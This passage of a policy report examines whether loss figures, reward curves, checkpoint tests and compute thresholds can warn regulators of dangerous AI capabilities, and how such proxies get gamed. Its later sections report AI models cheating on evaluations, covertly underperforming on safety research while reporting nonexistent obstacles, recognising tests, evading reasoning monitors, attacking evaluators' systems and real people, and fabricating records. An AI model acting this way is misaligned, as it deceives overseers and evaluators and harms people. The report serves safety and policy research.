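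A dispute about "emergent" abilities involved similar arithmetic. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models performed near chance until they reached a certain size. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that changing the scoring rule could remove some of these jumps. For example, if the loss on a 20-token answer falls steadily from 0.20 to 0.05 per token, the share of completely correct answers rises from 2% to 37%. Lourie and colleagues report that later work found other jumps that remain whatever the metric. A smoother metric helps with forecasting, but a regulator usually cares about the abrupt metric, because an exploit that is 90% correct generally doesn't work.

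### How often the predictions succeed

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 ordinary benchmark tasks from an earlier study of scaling. As loss fell, performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

The experimental set-up explains some of this. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them showed clearly different trends there. On a test of common sense, for example, scores rose and fell in the first study but improved steadily in the second. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On another test, the second study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects, and the second project's models had at most a billion parameters, so the 39% may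 not apply to frontier models.

The choice of validation text also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. At a given loss, the RedPajama models did better than the C4 models on a conversational question-answering test when loss was measured on C4 text, but worse when it was measured on computer code.

Other results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that loss and similar measures fitted task accuracy closely, with an R² above 0.95. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes, trained on differently expanded data, all fell on a single curve from loss to performance. But the small models scored close to chance on harder tests, such as programming, so for those the study measured how well each model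 predicted the correct answer. It was therefore predicting one kind of loss from another, which skips the step from loss to accuracy, where small errors grow. A close fit to existing models also doesn't show that these measures can forecast how new models will perform.

These findings may be compatible. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a 2025 finding that loss corresponds to ability across model sizes and architectures as long as the pretraining data stays the same. That condition can hold when a developer scales up one recipe, but it usually doesn't when a regulator compares models from different companies or successive models from one company.

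Post-training can weaken the link further. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared small models' pretraining loss with their accuracy on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Models with lower loss were usually more accurate, but in three of the five groups, some were less accurate than models with higher loss.

Specialised models may be less predictable too. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that chemistry models had lower loss as they grew, but their performance varied a lot between tasks. The study suggests that developers may need small, direct tests of the target task during training.

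### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models (its models before post-training). His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed loss as a common measure of progress, on which developers could base shared limits. The loss is measured on a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of training, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table gives the main figures, with the loss converted into a typical (geometric average) probability.

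| Loss | Probability given to the correct next token | Model | Abilities OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Later models | Large advances in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model | Solutions to long-standing mathematical problems |
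| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Future models | Unknown |

Small changes in loss went with very large changes in ability. But Pachocki acknowledges, in a passage that Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises, that it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A regulator could use loss to decide when to look more closely for new abilities, but not to predict which ones will appear.

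Even the size of the next step is uncertain, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Pachocki lists this among the metric's limits, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 is 27% of the possible improvement if the lowest possible loss is 0.50, but 64% if it is 0.65.

Mowshowitz raises a more basic objection in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Lower loss and better mathematical performance go together in practice, but almost everything about these models improves over time, so the correlation doesn't show how much of that improvement in mathematics came from lower loss.

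Loss also doesn't measure what post-training adds. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A regulator watching only loss would have thought that progress had nearly stopped, just as reasoning models were transforming what AI could do. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as the values suggest, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

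Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing down its steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A falling loss is therefore also a sign that reading models' written reasoning will become a less reliable way to oversee them.

### Reward curves

Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of loss on a broad body of text. Developers track the reward, often the share of practice problems the model solves, and that depends on which problems they choose. Adding easy problems raises the average reward even if the model hasn't improved.

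Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the compute used for reinforcement learning, *R*₀ the starting success rate, *A* the ceiling, *C*mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* the steepness of the curve. The fit uses results on 1,000 problems held out from training, with 16 attempts at each. These problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so the curve doesn't show what happens to other skills.

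Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such curves predict performance more widely. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning.

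The S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. In the later steps, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other model began to level off.

A regulator would need to know which formula applies. Suppose a model started at a success rate of 20%, has reached 50% and has a ceiling of 80%, with *B* equal to 1. If compute doubles, both formulas predict about 60%. If it grows tenfold, the S-curve predicts 75% and the straight line 85%. In 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate it doubles every four to six weeks, so a forecast tested over one doubling covers only that long.

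Progress on the training problems may also be a poor guide to other skills. When Cheng and colleagues gave a Gemma model the same mathematics training, its performance on many other tasks moved in the opposite direction to Qwen's. A rising reward in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that hacking ability is rising too.

The success rate on a single attempt also doesn't show what a persistent user could achieve. On a puzzle called BoxNet, training raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt, and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. On mathematics tests, training usually raised the single-attempt rate but lowered the rate over many attempts. The rate over many attempts matters more to an attacker who can easily check results and retry, but the reward curve doesn't show it.

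### Testing during training

A developer can test checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, instead of forecasting. But scores can fluctuate between checkpoints. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) examined these fluctuations in seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, on nine kinds of task.

Noise makes a simple alarm unreliable. Suppose a model's true score is five points below the alarm level and each test has a standard error of three points. One test has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, but 20 independent tests have about a 60% chance of producing at least one. Requiring two high scores in a row cuts the 60% chance to about 4% but delays the warning.

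OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal use and public release) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI also tracks signs of misaligned behaviour from step to step during reinforcement learning, and uses them to help decide whether to continue or change a run. Those signs concern what the model tends to do, so they may not show that a well-behaved model has become much better at hacking.

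Fine-tuning can sometimes reveal an ability early. A small model may fail at a task because it hasn't learned to apply what it knows, and training it on a few examples can correct that. If it then succeeds, a larger model may soon succeed without fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues tested this on ordinary benchmarks in 2024 and, in some cases, could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have an ability. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that gives up to about ten months' warning. To use the method for a dangerous skill, evaluators would have to teach that skill to a model, which is itself risky.

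### Changes of slope

Faster improvement on a capability index is another possible warning. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared and by 14 points a year afterward. After three months, the faster trend is only two points ahead, less than the uncertainty in a typical score. Claude Fable 5's score, for example, is uncertain by about three points either way, and the gap between the trends would take about five months to exceed that. Combining several models' scores would reveal the change sooner.

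The slope of a loss trend can change too. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project see remarkable acceleration in OpenAI's figures over the past year or so. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

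These signals have little track record of predicting dangerous capabilities. Researchers have tested loss formulas, reward curves and early fine-tuning mainly on ordinary tasks such as mathematics, programming and answering questions. The closest to a test on a dangerous skill is OpenAI's finding that a loss below 0.80 was associated with hacking ability, but OpenAI identified this link in hindsight, from its own models. The capability index has better support as a proxy for autonomy because it closely tracks METR's time horizon, but nobody has shown that a change in its slope predicts a particular danger.

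### What a regulator could obtain

Companies hold most of this information and usually treat it as a trade secret. Neither the EU's threshold nor those of the American states use loss. OpenAI published its loss figures voluntarily, and Microsoft soon followed. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lorica, Anthropic has since shared loss measurements as well.

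Microsoft's figure is comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same test text and tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens. Anthropic's tokeniser produces many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token, as David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. Suppose one company's tokeniser divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and another's into 1,300. If both models predict the whole passage equally well and the first has a loss of 0.80 per token, the second has a loss of 0.62. The second model would appear to have passed the 0.68–0.70 range even though it predicts the text no better than the first.

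Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests using bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. In the example, both models would get the same score. This corrects for differences in tokenisers but not in training data, so a model trained on more code would still look better on a test made of code.

A regulator could write secret test text in several fields and ask each developer to run its base model on that text. The developer would return a few numbers without sharing its weights or training data. The regulator would still have to trust the developer to run the right model, or send someone to watch. It would also need results from earlier models to interpret the numbers, and a separate measure of what post-training adds.

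Reward curves are harder to use. To interpret one, an outsider would need access to training records that show which problems the developer chose, how it graded them and whether it changed either during the run.

Some outside evaluators now have such access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Mowshowitz, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026. METR may sample checkpoints and training records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected checkpoints and training data.

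Both projects look for misbehaviour and don't try to forecast capabilities. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. The agreements are also voluntary, and a report published after four months of work would come too late to warn a regulator about a training run already under way. To give that warning in time, evaluators would need permission to share worrying results during training.

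## What happens to a proxy once decisions depend on it?

If a regulator acted on loss figures, reward curves or any other proxy, developers would have a reason to influence it, and the link between the proxy and the danger might weaken. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his remark that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Keith Hoskin later reworded it and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops working once people aim at it.

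### Four ways the link can break

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four forms of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

Regressional Goodhart arises because no proxy matches its goal perfectly, so the models with the highest scores tend to be lucky as well as capable. If noise makes up a fifth of the variation in a benchmark's scores, a model that scores 10 points above average has an expected true ability only 8 points above average. This form is the easiest to correct because an evaluator who knows how noisy the test is can adjust for it.

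Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a score into a range where the earlier relationship between the score and the capability no longer holds. On CyberGym, vague tasks limit the realistic maximum to about 95%. Up to that point, a higher score indicates more skill, but a score of 99% would more likely mean that the model had seen the answers.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that learns to score long answers highly, because informative answers tend to be both long and good. A model trained to maximise that score then writes longer answers that are no better.

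Adversarial Goodhart is deliberate manipulation of the proxy. A developer might train a model on the test questions, or the model might look up the answers. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models in its experiments as too weak for such strategies. By 2026, evaluators were regularly catching models using them.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from optimizing a proxy depends on the tail of the distribution of its errors. If very large errors are common enough, pushing the proxy higher becomes useless for the goal (a "weak" Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (a "strong" one). Chance rarely moves the score on a 200-question test by more than about seven percentage points, but a leaked answer key could add 50. So when answers may have leaked, the top scores need the most checking.

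### Leaked questions and selective reporting

On a dangerous-capability test, a score that is too high causes a false alarm, and one that is too low hides a danger. Developers usually want high scores on general benchmarks and low scores on dangerous-capability tests, so one company can have opposite incentives on two tests of the same model.

Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, inflates scores. If a share *q* of the questions leaked and the model memorised the answers, a model that would otherwise score *a* will score *q* + (1 − *q*)*a*. For example, a model with a true score of 50% will score 60% if a fifth of the questions leaked. An evaluator can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the two scores. But with 200 old questions and 200 new ones, the difference has a standard error of about five points, so the evaluator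 would only just detect a ten-point inflation.

Keeping the questions private prevents most leaks, though the questions still reach the developer's servers if the evaluator tests the model there. But it also stops outsiders from finding errors in the answer key, and a developer can still tune a model to a test's style without seeing any questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes this risk on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users write their own prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The leaderboard has no answer key to leak, but a model can still overfit to the formats and topics that are popular there.

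Chatbot Arena also shows how selective reporting can distort a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few preferred companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of head-to-head votes. The gain depends on how much the versions differ, but when the researchers submitted their own models to the site, they found that scores could rise even with identical or nearly identical versions.

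On a hazard test, a developer could do the reverse, testing ten configurations and reporting only the least alarming result. A regulator could require developers to register every test before running it and to publish every result. This would work for tests run by an outside organisation, which has its own records, but a developer could still run unregistered trials internally to choose which configuration to register.

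### Cheating by the models

AI agents can also inflate their own scores. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

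The cheating made the model's time horizon almost meaningless. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because this removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR considered none of these numbers robust but still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

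Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the safety startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures this across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Suppose two models would each solve 40% of a benchmark's tasks without cheating, but one cheats at the lowest of these rates and the other at the highest. If cheating always works and is equally likely on every task, their scores depend heavily on how the evaluator treats cheating.

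| Treatment of cheating | Score of the model that cheats in 0.8% of runs | Score of the model that cheats in 62.8% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as success | 40.5% | 77.7% |
| Counts as failure | 39.7% | 14.9% |
| Run discarded | 40% | 40%, from little more than a third of the runs |

The two models are equally able, but the second looks either far stronger or far weaker than the first. Discarding the runs with cheating gives the right answer here only because the cheating is random. If a model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, discarding those runs leaves the easier tasks and inflates its score.

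An evaluator can't fix this by applying a standard correction for each model, because a model's cheating rate also depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate of any model on the benchmark. On Gray Swan's tests, its rate was 4.1%. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute found that all five models it checked had cheated on hacking tests, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, with no clear link between cheating rate and capability. The institute attributes much of the difference to training methods, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

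The main remedy is to read the records of what the model did. The institute used another language model to read them and treats its figures as lower bounds, because that monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models themselves was less reliable, because they described their own rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time.

Some cheating is also evidence of the ability being tested. During one hacking task that the institute had accidentally made unsolvable, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. Scoring that run as a failure would follow the benchmark's rules but hide a sign of hacking skill.

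A low cheating rate can be hard to interpret too. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR warned that it might become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker at 0.8%, was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some of OpenAI's tests, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This doesn't show that the 0.8% figure is wrong, since a real improvement in training would produce the same number.

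### Weak elicitation and sandbagging

Scores can also be too low because evaluators didn't try hard enough or deliberately limited the model. The AI Security Institute capped each task in its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The institute could not have calculated a reliable time horizon without the cap, but an attacker who could pay for more tokens would not be bound by it.

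Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model or its developer. A developer can sandbag without falsifying anything, by using a mediocre prompt or stopping early. According to Kumari, Anthropic's 2026 risk report suggests that a model might sandbag to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the clearest recent case of covert underperformance, though it was not on a hazard test. Its researchers noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave the model matched programming tasks under different descriptions. It met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Mowshowitz quotes these figures in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms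 on Safety Research Tasks*.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly. The motive makes little difference to someone reading the score, because the task description alone lowered it by more than a third. The model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform in most of the original sessions, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

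Small dips in hazard scores are much weaker evidence, because noise could easily explain them. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, and Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging, though he says this is mostly because he worries about it in general.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test can change its behaviour for it. The AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. (凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, also gives this figure.)

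A model can consider that a situation may be a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic has tried to measure whether models act on it, by having an investigator examine the model's internal activity and a judge score the findings. Cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this method linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

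Surprisingly, models can behave worse in a test than in real use. OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The model's guess about the test's purpose mattered most. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, OpenAI found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models.

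These tests measure what a model is inclined to do, while capability tests measure what it can do. Recognising a capability test doesn't give a model skills it lacks, so apart from cheating and luck, awareness can only leave the score unchanged or lower it. A high hazard score therefore remains good evidence of ability even if the model knew it was being tested, while a low score is weaker evidence of inability. The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 held anything back, since models do very well in hacking contests, which are obviously tests.

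A model could also get a low capability score simply by misreading the test. If it mistakes a virology exam for a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests, it may answer vaguely, and the evaluators may conclude that it lacks the knowledge. Testing a version without safety training reduces this problem, but the OpenAI case suggests that a model can underperform without openly refusing.

Evaluators try to make tests more realistic. Anthropic, for example, has built scenarios from real internal transcripts. This work has to be repeated because each new generation of models notices flaws that the last one missed. A model's belief that a scenario is simulated isn't a good reason to dismiss its behaviour in that scenario. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which the model tried to attack real people during a hacking test.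 In replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

### How well auditors detect sandbagging

The best controlled evidence comes from a contest that the AI Security Institute ran with partners, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. A second team had 160 hours of work to identify which models had been trained this way. It classified one of the five correctly, wrongly flagging all three honest models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

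Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know a model's real ability doesn't need that proof and can use the higher score.

A later experiment tested a harder case, in which the evaluators were weaker than the model and couldn't produce many correct answers themselves. Combining two training methods recovered between 88% and 99% of full performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the model learned to satisfy the weaker evaluators without becoming more accurate.

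Both experiments used models that researchers had trained to underperform, so the results may not carry over to a model that began underperforming without such training. Taylor and colleagues warn that such a model could be easier to catch if it reasoned openly about its plan, or harder if it resisted the extra training. Open reasoning is becoming less likely. According to 凤凰网, the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that take strong students about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model it tested could manage only problems that take them about six. The extra training also requires permission to train the model, which outside evaluators often lack, and, for a dangerous skill, correct demonstrations of that skill.

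### Is compute harder to game?

Compute is in one sense harder to game than a test score. A developer can lower a hazard score through careless testing without making the model less capable, but training with less compute usually does make it less capable, as Heim and Koessler pointed out. If the developer instead leaves some compute out of the count, cloud providers' bills could reveal the omission.

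But a developer can stay just below a threshold by giving up very little ability. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could avoid the EU's presumption by using about a tenth less compute. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute as steeply as Ho and colleagues estimated, the model would lose about as much ability as the best models gain in 11 days.

Developers also have some discretion over what to count. Suppose pre-training takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, generating synthetic data takes 1.5 × 10²⁴ and reasoning training takes 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, just over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but without the synthetic data it is 9 × 10²⁴. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, the compute used to generate synthetic data counts, but a developer who uses the same data for several models has to decide how to divide that compute among them. Distillation leaves out even more compute,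 because the student model's total normally excludes the teacher's training.

A company could also make another developer's model much more capable while staying below the guidelines' one-third compute limit for modifications. The reasoning training behind o1, for example, probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's compute.

Companies have designed products around a similar threshold. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 was legal to export until the government rewrote the rule a year later to cover it.

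Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer shrank a training run to fit under a threshold or never planned a larger one. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it volunteered the figure while supporting a lower threshold, so the disclosure is not evidence of avoidance. A regulator could borrow a method from economists who study tax avoidance and check whether reported compute totals cluster just below the threshold. That method works well with thousands of taxpayers, but only a few dozen models are anywhere near a threshold, and their totals are the most sensitive to accounting choices.

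### Several measures, spot checks and outside testers

Using several unrelated measures makes gaming harder. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of slipping past each of three tests, and the tests fail independently, it has a 0.1% chance of slipping past all three. But if the tests fail for the same reason, for example because the model recognises them all and holds back, the chance is still close to 10%. Three multiple-choice exams therefore give less protection than one exam, a record of the model's behaviour in real use and a measure of its training compute.

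OpenAI follows this approach when it measures alignment. It combines fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI auditors that adapt their attempts to provoke misbehaviour. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. Each method has gaps. For example, observing real use can miss rare failures, and when a safeguard blocks a model, observers can't see what it would have done next.

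Spot checks mainly deter misreporting by developers. If a regulator reruns a random tenth of a developer's tests, a developer that misreported five results has about a 41% chance of being caught at least once, and one that misreported 20 has about an 88% chance. The regulator needs the same model version, tools and settings to tell a false report from an ordinary difference in method. Spot checks are much less useful against a sandbagging model, which may underperform in the regulator's test too.

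Outside testers have less reason to want a particular result, but they depend on the developer for access. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before it could publish its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. Mowshowitz describes Apollo Research's newer agreement with OpenAI, under which Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

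## What should regulators do while the proxies remain unreliable?

Whether an unreliable proxy is good enough to act on depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Let *M* be the harm from missing a dangerous model, *F* the harm from acting against a harmless one, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous. On average, acting causes (1 − *p*)*F* of harm and doing nothing causes *pM*, so acting does less harm whenever *p* is above *F* / (*F* + *M*).

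If missing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm and requiring notification for a safe one does 1, the regulator should require notification for any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the action is a ban, and banning a safe model does 50 units of harm, the chance has to exceed 33%.

In the earlier example of 200 models, a fairly good proxy flagged 28, of which 9 were dangerous. A flagged model therefore has a 32% chance of being dangerous, which is easily high enough to justify a notification but slightly too low to justify a ban.

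| Who must comply | Harmless models affected | Dangerous models missed | Total cost if the duty is a notification | Total cost if the duty is a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The 28 flagged models | 19 | 1 | 119 | 1,050 |
| All 200 models | 190 | 0 | 190 | 9,500 |

The table assumes that notification prevents all the harm, but how much it prevents depends on what the regulator does with the reports. If notification prevents only a tenth of the harm, the benefit of flagging a dangerous model falls from 100 to 10 and the cut-off rises from 1% to 9%. Requiring notification would still be worthwhile for the flagged models, but no longer for all 200, of which 5% are dangerous.

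Nobody knows the real costs, and people who disagree about AI policy often have estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. This explains much of the disagreement between the positions below.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose matching the regulatory action to the quality of the evidence. When a model crosses a compute threshold, it comes to the regulator's attention and its developer has to spend money on understanding the risks. The results of capability evaluations then determine which safeguards the model needs. A regulator could also require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary.

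*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late 2024 article in Transformer, adds that without a filter, every new model would need expensive tests, which many startups couldn't afford. It suggests setting the threshold just above the models already known to be safe, testing every model that crosses it, and raising it if the next generation also proves harmless.

This works if new dangers appear first in the models trained with the most compute. That was a reasonable expectation in 2024, but OpenAI then used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the threshold had risen after every harmless generation, some of the most capable models in the world could now fall below it. Transformer's article predicted part of this problem when the first reasoning models appeared. It suggested also covering models as capable as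 those above the threshold, though it called this "a bit of a fudge".

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing compute-threshold regime attaches a duty to inference. It still describes such thresholds as a useful pre-screen, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

### Combining measures and counting users

After vetoing a bill with a compute threshold in September 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sorts possible thresholds by what they measure: the developer (such as number of employees), the resources used to build the model (such as training compute), the model itself (such as its score on a hacking test) or its impact (such as number of users). It recommends choosing the measure that fits the purpose of the rule. A revenue threshold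 makes sense for sparing startups, for example, but a regulator trying to prevent misuse should look at test results.

Bommasani and colleagues then ask when each quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on all three. Test results arrive only after training, and user numbers only after release. They conclude that regulators shouldn't use compute alone, and that if regulators use it at all, it may work best as an easy first screen. They find test results and impact more promising in principle but not yet practical.

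When a rule combines measures, its effect depends heavily on whether a model must cross one threshold or all of them. Suppose a compute threshold catches 70% of dangerous models and a benchmark threshold catches 80%, each also flags 10% of harmless models, and their errors are independent. Among the 200 models, a rule that applies to a model above either threshold catches 9.4 of the ten dangerous ones on average, but only 21% of the models it flags are dangerous. A rule that requires a model to be above both catches 5.6 on average, and 75% of the models it flags are dangerous. The first rule is therefore better suited to a duty to notify, and the second to a ban.

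The American combination of compute and revenue is a weaker measure of danger. If revenue is unrelated to whether a model is dangerous, adding a revenue requirement doesn't make the models that still qualify any more likely to be dangerous.

Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users as a criterion, to catch the most widely used models. This number matters for harms that grow with use, such as a fault in a model that many hospitals rely on. In the error-cost rule, having more users mainly increases the harm from a miss and hardly changes the probability that the model is dangerous. The number of users is a poor criterion for biological weapons, where a single user could be enough. Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers may not know how many people use a model, especially if its weights are public.

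### What experts thought in 2024

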